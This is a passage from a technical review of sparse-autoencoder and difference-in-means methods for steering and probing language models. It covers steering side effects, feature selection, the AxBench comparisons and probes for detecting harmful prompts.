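Hiramatsu and colleagues use differences to split a difference-in-means vector into parts, a method they call Steering Vector Dissection. It has five steps:

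1. Collect the activation at every token of the responses in the positive and negative sets.
2. Match each positive activation with the negative activation in the same batch that has the highest cosine similarity, and subtract.
3. Train a BatchTopK SAE on the differences, with 16 features, of which 4 are active on average.
4. Steer with each decoder direction on ten general instructions, and have a language model describe how the answers changed.
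5. Keep the directions that language-model judges consider relevant, accurately described and distinct from one another.

The matching in step 2 is meant to cancel whatever comes from the token itself and leave the difference in context. Statisticians use a similar technique to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. Both methods can cancel a confound only if the comparison group contains suitable matches. For example, if praise never appears in the negative texts, every match for a flattering answer will lack it, so the difference will still include praise. Matching may also select the negative activations that most resemble the target behaviour, which would make the measured change too small.

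The SAE has no decoder offset b₀, and Hiramatsu and colleagues do not centre the data. An offset could absorb the average difference between the sets, which is roughly the vector they want to split. Without one, the SAE has to build each difference entirely from its 16 directions.

The method builds on sparse shift autoencoders, but their guarantee doesn't apply to it because its coefficients can't be negative, its encoder has a threshold, and every pair contrasts a positive text with a negative one. Hiramatsu and colleagues say the decomposition is not unique, since it depends on the starting weights, the sample of data and the number of features.

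Step 4 describes a feature from the steered answers, whereas the usual descriptions come from the texts that activate the feature. This is an advantage because those texts can fail to predict the effects of steering, as they did for Anthropic's gender-bias feature. A side effect would still go unnoticed if it didn't appear in the answers to the ten instructions.

### Are the parts purer than the whole?

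Hiramatsu and colleagues tested the method on two contrasts: biomedical versus general answers, and unsafe versus safe answers. Each set had 8,192 prompts with responses. They list this as a limitation, since a difference-in-means vector needs far fewer. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about half and three-quarters of each model's depth, giving eight settings. In Qwen's later layer, the biomedical vector split into four usable directions: cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings, and diseases with their complications.

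To measure consistency, they steered with each direction on 128 new instructions and had a language model name the most prominent concept steering added to each answer. The score is the average cosine similarity between text embeddings of these names. The table gives the average score of the surviving directions and, in brackets, how many survived. The last two columns give results when the SAE is replaced with singular value decomposition (SVD) or with differences drawn at random from the training data.

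| Contrast, model and depth | Difference in means | SAE | SVD | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, Qwen, half | 0.19 | 0.33 (4) | 0.40 (4) | 0.21 (3) |
| Biomedical, Qwen, three-quarters | 0.21 | 0.33 (4) | 0.45 (3) | 0.19 (2) |
| Biomedical, Llama, half | 0.18 | 0.46 (2) | 0.55 (5) | 0.25 (1) |
| Biomedical, Llama, three-quarters | 0.14 | 0.41 (4) | 0.33 (1) | 0.39 (2) |
| Unsafe, Qwen, half | 0.50 | 0.44 (7) | 0.38 (7) | 0.55 (2) |
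| Unsafe, Qwen, three-quarters | 0.24 | 0.42 (5) | 0.45 (4) | 0.23 (1) |
| Unsafe, Llama, half | 0.19 | 0.55 (6) | 0.37 (4) | 0.28 (2) |
| Unsafe, Llama, three-quarters | 0.16 | 0.29 (4) | 0.39 (1) | none |

The SAE directions scored higher than the difference-in-means vector in seven of the eight settings. In the other setting, the difference-in-means vector represented a single narrow topic, cyberattacks.

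That exception suggests a problem with the measure. A vector for biomedicine should bring up different subjects in different answers, so its low score may reflect a broad concept rather than entanglement. The score also depends only on the most prominent concept in each answer. A direction that always added both praise and agreement could score highly if the judge always named the praise. The score therefore measures consistency but not selectivity, which would require measuring the effect on other concepts.

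Filtering explains part of the improvement, because step 5 keeps only directions whose effects reliably match their descriptions. Random differences that survived the same filter beat the difference-in-means vector in five of the seven settings where any survived. Across those seven settings, the mean score was 0.24 for the difference-in-means vector, 0.30 for the random differences and 0.42 for the SAE directions, so filtering alone accounts for about a third of the gain. The SAE contributed more clearly by supplying more usable candidates, since 36 of its 128 directions survived the filter, compared with 13 of 128 random differences.

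The measurements also rely heavily on language models, which described the directions, filtered them and named the concepts behind the scores. Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels to check these judgements against and didn't report how often the models agreed.

### The comparison with singular value decomposition

SVD is an older and simpler way to break a set of vectors into parts. It finds the direction that accounts for the most squared length in the data, then the best direction orthogonal to the first, and so on. This can mix concepts whose directions overlap. If half of the differences are A and the other half are B, the singular vectors lie along A + B and A − B. Steering with A − B would promote one concept and suppress the other. A sparsity limit would instead favour A and B themselves.

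Despite this, SVD scored higher than the SAE in five of the eight settings, and their averages over all eight were almost equal, at 0.41 for SVD and 0.40 for the SAE. Some of the SVD figures are based on a single surviving direction. SVD also had twice as many candidates, since each singular vector can point either way, but only 29 of its 256 survived.

SVD and the SAE found different concepts. From the biomedical contrast, SVD also produced directions for climate change and neural networks. From the unsafe contrast, SVD often produced directions for safety warnings and legal compliance, while the SAE produced more directions for the harmful topics themselves. Hiramatsu and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general and that researchers should choose based on the concepts they need.

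The methods diverged more as Hiramatsu and colleagues increased the number of dimensions, which they tested on the unsafe contrast in Qwen's earlier layer.

| Features or singular vectors | SAE: score (survivors) | SVD: score (survivors) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.44 (7) | 0.38 (7) |
| 32 | 0.48 (8) | 0.38 (8) |
| 64 | 0.54 (18) | 0.35 (7) |
| 128 | 0.56 (33) | 0.35 (11) |

A larger SAE divided the contrast into finer concepts, while SVD mostly did not. This is because asking SVD for more directions leaves the first 16 unchanged and adds weaker ones, but a larger SAE learns a new dictionary and can split the smaller SAE's features. It is unclear how far to take this, because feature splitting also increases the number of narrow, consistent features. Hiramatsu and colleagues treat the size as dependent on the application. They used 16 features in the main tests to limit the cost of the judges,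 and note that even then the directions did not cover all the biomedical concepts in the data.

A second random seed produced broadly similar concepts, though 43 directions survived instead of 36 and the concepts differed in their level of detail. The SAE also reconstructed the difference-in-means vectors with an average cosine of 0.96, after Hiramatsu and colleagues rescaled them to the typical length of the training differences. This is a better fit than general-purpose SAEs usually achieve, but a wrong decomposition can fit just as well, and these vectors are averages of the same differences the SAE was trained on.

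Hiramatsu and colleagues also found that a vector for unsafe content contained refusal components that partly offset its effect. They used the SAE only to find the direction of such a component, which they then removed by ordinary projection. They compared that direction with one from SVD, but not with an ordinary difference-in-means vector for refusal, so the experiment does not show that an SAE was needed to find it.

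## Whether steering one feature leaves other concepts alone

Most steering experiments measure whether a vector brings out its target concept, and perhaps whether the text stays fluent. Few measure the effect on other concepts, which is needed to show that a sparse autoencoder has separated them. Mueller and colleagues tested separation directly by labelling every sentence for several concepts, steering one concept and measuring all of them.

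### Four labelled concepts in every sentence

They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and scientific. The grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences.

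Because the grammar controls every label, the researchers could also choose how often two concepts occurred together. In the main experiments, they increased the correlation between scientific content and positivity, up to 1. The two concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a feature that had merged them would score badly.

Mueller and colleagues studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs, sparse shift autoencoders, and an autoencoder called SpADE that makes weaker assumptions about the shape of concepts. For comparison, they used published SAEs trained on ordinary text and logistic probes trained on the labels.

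### Most features detect one concept, but no concept has one feature

The simplest detection score is the average best correlation that Joshi and colleagues used for sparse shift autoencoders. Four further measures show why a score is low:

| Measure | High when | Result for the SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | Each feature helps to predict only one concept | High |
| Completeness | A single feature is enough to predict a concept | Low |
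| Informativeness | All the features together predict the concept accurately | High |
| Explicitness | A simple classifier can make that prediction | High |

The SAEs therefore split each concept across several features without mixing concepts much. To find out how many features a concept needs, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of them. For most types of SAE, the probes stopped improving noticeably at about ten features, but with ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50. Since even these simple grammatical and topical concepts are spread over several features, there is little reason to expect a single feature for sycophancy.

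Supervised probes identified the concepts better than any SAE, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation in the training sentences reached 0.9. The probes' scores were steady at correlations up to 0.5 but fell sharply at 0.9 and above, while those of sparse shift autoencoders hardly declined. The published SAEs did about as well as the best ones trained on the grammar's sentences, which suggests that a large general dataset can replace one designed specially for this purpose.

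### Steering one concept and measuring the rest

For each concept value, such as "science" or "past", Mueller and colleagues chose the feature that correlated with it best. They set this feature to five times its highest activation on the training sentences and added the reconstruction error back. Probes on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. If Sᵢⱼ is the size of the change in value j after steering feature i, the two scores are

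selectivity of feature i = Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ
independence of concept i = Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Sⱼᵢ

Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its target concept with its combined effects on other concepts. Independence compares the effect of a concept's own feature on that concept with the combined effects of other concepts' features on it. Both combined effects exclude other values of the same concept, because making a text more scientific necessarily makes it less like news or fantasy. The table gives the averages, with the most selective single feature in brackets.

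| SAE, correlation in training | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.32 | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.24 |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.30 | 0.29 (0.52) | 0.23 |
| TopK, 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.60 | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.43 |
| TopK, 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.49 | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.76 |
| Sparse shift, 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.42 | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.50 |
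| Sparse shift, 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.37 | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.72 |

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the combined side effects exceeded the intended effect in every setting. Mueller and colleagues had instead predicted that steering would sometimes fail to change the target concept but would leave other concepts alone, because each feature detected one concept but captured only part of it.

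The scores look worse than they are because each one sums the side effects on seven to nine other values. With eight other values, a selectivity of 0.25 means the average side effect is about half the size of the intended effect, and 0.84 means it is about a seventh. A shift from present to past also counts twice, once for each tense. The scores are therefore better for comparing SAEs within this benchmark than for judging how much damage steering does.

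Correlated training data does not explain the side effects. Steering had substantial side effects even in SAEs trained on almost uncorrelated concepts, and raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased selectivity in four of the six comparisons.

The experiment was limited to two small models and sentences from a grammar with four concepts. It also applied sparse shift autoencoders to the final layer but the other SAEs to a middle one. The final-layer probes were accurate on normal activations and at chance on concepts they weren't meant to detect, but setting a feature to five times its maximum produces activations that are far from normal, and the probes could be inaccurate on those. Mueller and colleagues report these scores only for SAE features, so the experiment does not show whether difference-in-means vectors would have been more or less selective.

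Other experiments, mostly without SAEs, found side effects in larger models and more realistic behaviours. Siu and colleagues found that social behaviours and moral and political judgements shifted most, whichever behaviour they steered. The average shift was over 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% in the other two models, while reasoning hardly changed. Social behaviours therefore have low independence, in the sense used above. Steering refusal had wide side effects, whereas successfully reducing hallucination usually had few.

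In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered seven behaviours with contrastive vectors in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how each vector affected the other behaviours. The cosine between two vectors was a statistically significant but modest predictor of these effects. Raj also found that steering strengths chosen to keep losses small on three tests of general ability could still harm abilities outside those tests.

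### Effects that add up can still be mixed

Mueller and colleagues conclude that interactions between features, where steering one changes how the model responds to another, don't account for low selectivity. They steered two features separately, added their effects on a concept, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. They call features whose effects add in this way disjoint.

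An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions P = (1, 0) and Q = (0, 1), and the final layer reads "science" along (1, 0.5) and "positive" along (0.5, 1).

| Vector added | Change in "science" | Change in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.5 | 1 |
| P + Q | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| P − 0.5Q | 0.75 | 0 |

The effects of P and Q add up exactly and their directions don't overlap, yet each feature changes both concepts because the later layers compute each concept from both directions. Additivity shows only that those layers respond roughly linearly. In a linear model, two features with the same direction would also have additive effects, so a high R² does not establish that features occupy separate subspaces.

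If side effects add up, a researcher can measure them and cancel them, as in the last row, where half of Q is subtracted. Pan and colleagues' Gram correction works on the same idea, but uses inner products between directions instead of measured effects. Cancelling measured side effects would mean using subtraction even when the features come from an SAE. Mueller and colleagues did not try this, and it would work reliably only if a feature had the same effects in every context.

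### Features that detect and features that control

The leading explanation for the gap between detection and steering is that they depend on different features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words.

To measure this, they first find the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most directly. They pass its decoder direction through the model's final normalisation and output layer, skipping the layers in between, a technique known as the logit lens. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which also appear on this list. The output score comes from an intervention. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. If the best-ranked token on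 the list then has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

(1 − r/V) · p

and subtract the same quantity for the model without the intervention. Because the second quantity is nearly zero for a neutral prompt, a single run of the model is enough to estimate the score, without any examples of the concept.

When 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B were scored, most features in the first half of each model had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few features scored highly on both.

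Their examples suggest how steering with an input feature goes wrong. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". Weak steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. Even features with high scores on both measures tended to behave this way; one for "contact" made the model write about lenses. By contrast, an output feature for "hair" in layer 22 produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

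Removing features with output scores below 0.9 roughly doubled the number of concept-related tokens in the steered text, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 per continuation. This test is partly circular because it counts tokens from the same list that defines the output score. Arad and colleagues also used the AxBench benchmark, in which a language model rates steered answers for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The combined score ranges from 0 to 2. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised Gemma 2 9B's combined score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

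The reported two- to threefold improvement compares the filtered features with lower scores that the benchmark's creators had published. Compared with the same study's own unfiltered results, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The benchmark also pairs each concept with one feature, so filtering removes the difficult concepts from the average rather than finding better features for them.

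A more basic problem for entanglement is that AxBench does not explicitly test concepts other than the target, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out. A high output score shows that a feature promotes the intended words, but the feature may also promote much else. The distinction between input and output features therefore better explains why steering is often weak than why it has side effects.

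Mueller and colleagues repeated their steering test with features chosen by gradient attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the final probe's score for a concept. The effects were generally much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. They suggest that this is because the method selects features for their large effects on the target concept without excluding those that also affect other concepts.

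Using several features per concept might help, since each one captures only part of the concept. But in the experiments in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steering success usually rose quickly as features were added, then levelled off or fell. Those tests, too, measured success on the target concept and not whether other concepts were left alone.

### One feature can have different effects in different contexts

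Why should a single direction change so many things? Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, starts from a first-order approximation. If a researcher adds αd to the activation h, a feature j in a later layer changes by about

α gⱼ(h)·d,

where the gradient gⱼ(h) describes how sensitive feature j is to small changes in h. The direction d is rarely orthogonal to the gradients of thousands of later features, so it moves many of them at once. The gradients also depend on h, which means that the same vector can have different effects in different texts. Within one text, however, the effects of two small changes add up. The formula thus accommodates both the additivity that Mueller and colleagues found and effects that vary with context.

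Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistent each feature's effect was across contexts. The score is the average absolute cosine between the change in the model's output logits (its scores for each possible next token) in one context and the average change over all contexts. In follow-up tests on new texts, groups of features averaged 0.80–0.88 in Pythia-70M and 0.54–0.61 in GPT-2 Small, but only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the two larger models, a feature's average effect is therefore a poor guide to its effect in a particular text.

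Some side effects were predictable without steering. Duan trained a regression on properties such as how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles its neighbours', then used it to rank features left out of training. In Llama, the features ranked cleanest disturbed 26% fewer later features, relative to the size of their effect, than those ranked messiest. The reduction was 13% in GPT-2 Small and 4% in Gemma, and was not statistically significant in Pythia. The best predictor also differed between models. These counts treat every disturbed feature as a side effect, but some may belong to the target concept because of feature splitting.

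Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined the shape of these varying effects. They removed one active feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in the logits:

Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

If removing a feature always has the same kind of effect, the changes it causes all point in one direction, and the average cosine between pairs of them is close to 1. The changes may instead point in either direction along one axis, form several clusters, stay within a space of a few dimensions, or scatter widely.

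The experiments compared two kinds of feature at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 features each. Value-like features relate to stable facts, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features help the model operate on whatever the prompt contains, for example by finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word that followed it.

Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, showed some other low-dimensional structure. Of the 239 pointer-like cases, three had effects in a single direction, three had effects within a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of these categories.

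Removing nine of the pointer-like features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task in which the model had to match words in the prompt to arbitrary labels. Removing nine similarly active features left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The effects of pointer-like features vary because a feature that helps the model copy a word has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

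The method may explain some of the rarity of single directions. The categories depend on chosen thresholds, and the test compares changes across the whole vocabulary, so a feature could reliably promote a concept while its effects on unrelated tokens varied. The value-like set is also very broad. For the ReLU SAE, it contains 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them probably have little to do with countries. Hoang and colleagues studied only one layer of one model, and they removed features instead of amplifying them.

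Even so, the results suggest that side effects are hard to cancel with a fixed correction. A researcher could subtract enough of a sentiment feature to offset the average side effect of a science feature, but that amount might be too large for one prompt and too small for another. Sycophancy may be especially hard to steer with a fixed vector, because the sycophantic answer depends on what the user said.

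### Do more interpretable features steer better?

Researchers often choose SAE features because their descriptions are clear. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether clarity predicts successful steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, covering five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how accurately a language model could use a feature's description to predict which texts would activate it, and measured steering with the AxBench score.

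The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE also steered better, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. Among SAEs with 160 or more active features, it was weak or slightly negative, and not statistically significant.

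Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best. To compute their criterion, Δ Token Confidence, they amplify a feature and measure how much the log-probability of the model's most likely next token changes, in either direction. Unlike the output score, this criterion does not use the words associated with the concept.

| Model | All features | Selected by output score | Selected by Δ Token Confidence |
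|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

They report a 52.52% improvement over selection by output score, which is the difference between two gains over unselected features, about 128% and 75%. Compared with selection by output score, the new criterion improved steering by about 30%. They also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which biases the results upward.

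After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not predict steering performance among the most effective features. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because they compared the steering score of the selected features with an interpretability score for the whole SAE. The two scores no longer covered the same features, so some loss of correlation was to be expected. The result does show that a high average interpretability score is a poor reason to choose one SAE over another for steering.

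The study does not establish whether interpretable features are more selective, because its steering score does not measure effects on other concepts. Selecting features that sharply change the model's predictions could even make side effects worse, as selection by gradient attribution slightly did. A researcher who wants to reduce sycophancy without reducing deserved praise would have to steer with each candidate feature and measure its effect on both.

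## How the methods compare with simple baselines

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes far more computing power than calculating a difference in means. To justify that extra computation, an SAE should steer or detect concepts better, or do something the simpler method can't. Most direct comparisons of steering and detection have favoured simpler methods, though some used SAE features that matched the concepts poorly. The case for SAEs is stronger when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for.

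### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training texts that contained it. The negative examples were 72 of Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions.

The detection score is the AUROC on new texts. Some of these are hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For steering, the model answers ten general instructions, five to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and five for the final score. The overall score is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings, each from 0 to 2, for concept, relevance and fluency,

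3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency),

which is zero if any rating is zero. The table gives averages over both models and all four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three kinds) | – | 0.615–0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
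| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains a single direction to both detect and steer. One of the fine-tuning figures covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

In AxBench, prompting was clearly best at steering, and SAE features were not competitive on either task. Difference in means also steered badly, scoring only 0.07 higher than the SAE features and 0.66 lower than prompting. It beat the SAE feature on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, and on just 52% at the later layer of Gemma-2-9B. These results give little reason to prefer difference in means to an SAE for steering if prompting is an option.

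Choosing features with the training texts raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so relying on descriptions caused most of its deficit in detection. This change did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered even worse than the SAE features, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best directions for detecting and steering differ.

Some of the SAE's poor performance may come from the benchmark. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the descriptions came from an automatic process that tends to pick out individual words and miss abstract ideas. When a description is wrong, the supervised methods still learn the described concept from the training texts, while the SAE steers with a feature that represents something else.

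The training texts also contain a confound, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones. The difference in means therefore partly represents which model wrote the text. Only the hard negatives in the test control for this, because GPT-4o mini wrote those too. A classifier that counted words scored 0.914, which suggests that the detection task was fairly easy.

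AxBench also tests only whether a method can add a concept, not whether it can remove one or leave other concepts unchanged. It did not include hybrids such as SDCV and SAE-RSV, which improved on plain difference in means in small tests in their own papers.

### How far better features close the gap

In several replies, researchers argue that Wu and colleagues used the wrong features. The best-known gain came from Arad and colleagues, who kept only features that strongly promote their associated words. The table compares their scores for Gemma-2-9B with those from AxBench.

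| Method and source of the score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without the filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with the filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means, AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered features seem to beat difference in means easily and to approach LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. However, most of the gain at layer 31 was present before filtering. Arad and colleagues used a different sample of instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and suggest that the instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher unfiltered scores.

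Arad and colleagues' averaging method may also have raised their scores. AxBench calculates the harmonic mean of the ratings for each answer and then averages the results, but Arad and colleagues describe averaging each rating over the answers first. Suppose one answer contains the concept but is gibberish, and is rated 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 0 for fluency. Another is fluent but lacks the concept, and is rated 0, 2 and 2. AxBench would score both answers 0, but averaging first gives 1, 2 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower score than AxBench's method. Because Arad and colleagues did not rerun difference in means or LoRA under their own conditions, their results don't show that filtered SAE features are better than either.

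Wang and colleagues got lower scores when they selected features by the same output score. On Gemma-2-9B, this selection scored 0.255, about a quarter of prompting's score in AxBench. Their own criterion consistently scored higher.

In the newest reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced automatic descriptions with labels written by people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A feature counted as predicting a tag if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They compared these predictions with the real tags, using an F1 score adjusted for how common each tag was. After excluding rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with each feature at its own best strength.

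On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on one layer and seven forums, so the other layer and the remaining four forums are a fairer test. Leaving out the output score made little difference, which suggests finding an accurate label matters more than Arad and colleagues' filter.

Part of the gain probably comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the old descriptions, and the selection kept only concepts for which the SAE had a good feature. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts, which nobody had selected to suit LoRA. The method also needs labels, so it loses the SAE's main advantage of not needing them. The tagged posts would also yield a difference-in-means vector for each topic, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not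 test one.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* also found labels useful for choosing features. Features whose directions resembled a supervised probe's tended to steer about as well as those with the best activation statistics.

Bhalla and colleagues defend SAEs differently, attributing many negative results to curved concepts that no single feature can capture. But a difference-in-means vector is also a single direction, so curvature alone doesn't explain why it outperforms SAE features.

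### Tasks that change the order

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) found that whether an SAE or a difference in means works better depends on the task. Xie compared activations on prompts with and without an instruction, such as a request to answer in lower case. The difference in means was calculated by subtracting the average activation without the instruction from the average with it. For the SAE, Xie chose single features that were often among the most active with the instruction but not without it. Xie then used each method to steer the model on prompts that lacked the instruction. For maths problems, the prompts differed in whether they included worked examples.

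| Task | Plain prompt | Instruction | Difference in means | Best SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON output | – | – | 97.6% | 43.9% |
| Lower case | 0% | 80.0% | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| Upper case | 0% | 70.1% | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K maths, Gemma-2-2B | 5.8% | 11.4% | 13.0% | 18.9% |
| GSM8K maths, Gemma-2-9B | 22.4% | 44.4% | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| SVAMP maths, Gemma-2-9B | 64.7% | 61.2% | 56.0% | 70.8% |

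The SAE feature did better in seven of eight comparisons across four maths benchmarks and two models. The exception was Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K. These maths scores count an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it.

Each result comes from a single run. The lower-case percentages are consistent with 86 and 83 successes out of 90, a difference of only three answers. The gap on JSON is far too large to be chance. Adding just the word "JSON" to the prompt achieved 67%, which was also higher than the best feature's result.

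The two kinds of task also used different models and steering schedules. For formatting, Xie steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B at a constant strength. For maths, Xie used base models and reduced the strength at each generated token t:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Here ω and k control how quickly the steering strength falls. It became small after eight or nine tokens, so steering mainly affected how the answer began. The difference in means usually made Gemma-2-9B start with "First", and simply adding this word to the prompt gave 58.2% on GSM8K, almost the same as steering. For Gemma-2-2B, adding "Since" gave 18.4%, compared with 18.9% for the SAE feature. The maths results may therefore reflect which opening word each vector promoted, and give little evidence of how well either method represents reasoning.

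The features' descriptions were again a poor guide to their effects. The best upper-case feature was described as being about rules in user agreements, and the two lower-case features as being about audio and punctuation. Steering with one feature whose description did mention JSON produced no valid JSON. For instructions to include a particular word, Xie found almost the same top features with and without the instruction, which left no promising feature to steer with.

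### Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

SAEs seemed more promising for detecting concepts in new kinds of text. A linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including one that reflects a coincidence in the training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should be less likely to do this. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea by detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B.

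The training set contained 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and the harmless ones included requests such as counting the words in a dangerous instruction. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training.

The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single SAE features could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half the gap.

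Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones (0.039 with the further-trained SAE). The information lost in reconstruction therefore mattered most on unfamiliar prompts. They consider it possible that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not have a small set of features for it.

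The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. It did not consider this experiment enough reason by itself, but other groups had found similar results for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. Smith and colleagues did not call SAEs useless, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested many more concepts in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this method with five standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

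The researchers chose the best classifier on validation data, once with SAE probes available and once without, to avoid picking winners by their test results. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than when SAE probes were unavailable. SAE probes also brought no consistent benefit with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often generalised worse to texts that differed from the training data.

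A clear feature may fail to generalise. In one task, a feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it responded to the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

The strength of the baseline also mattered. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token of each text, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from every token.

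### Tests against random dictionaries

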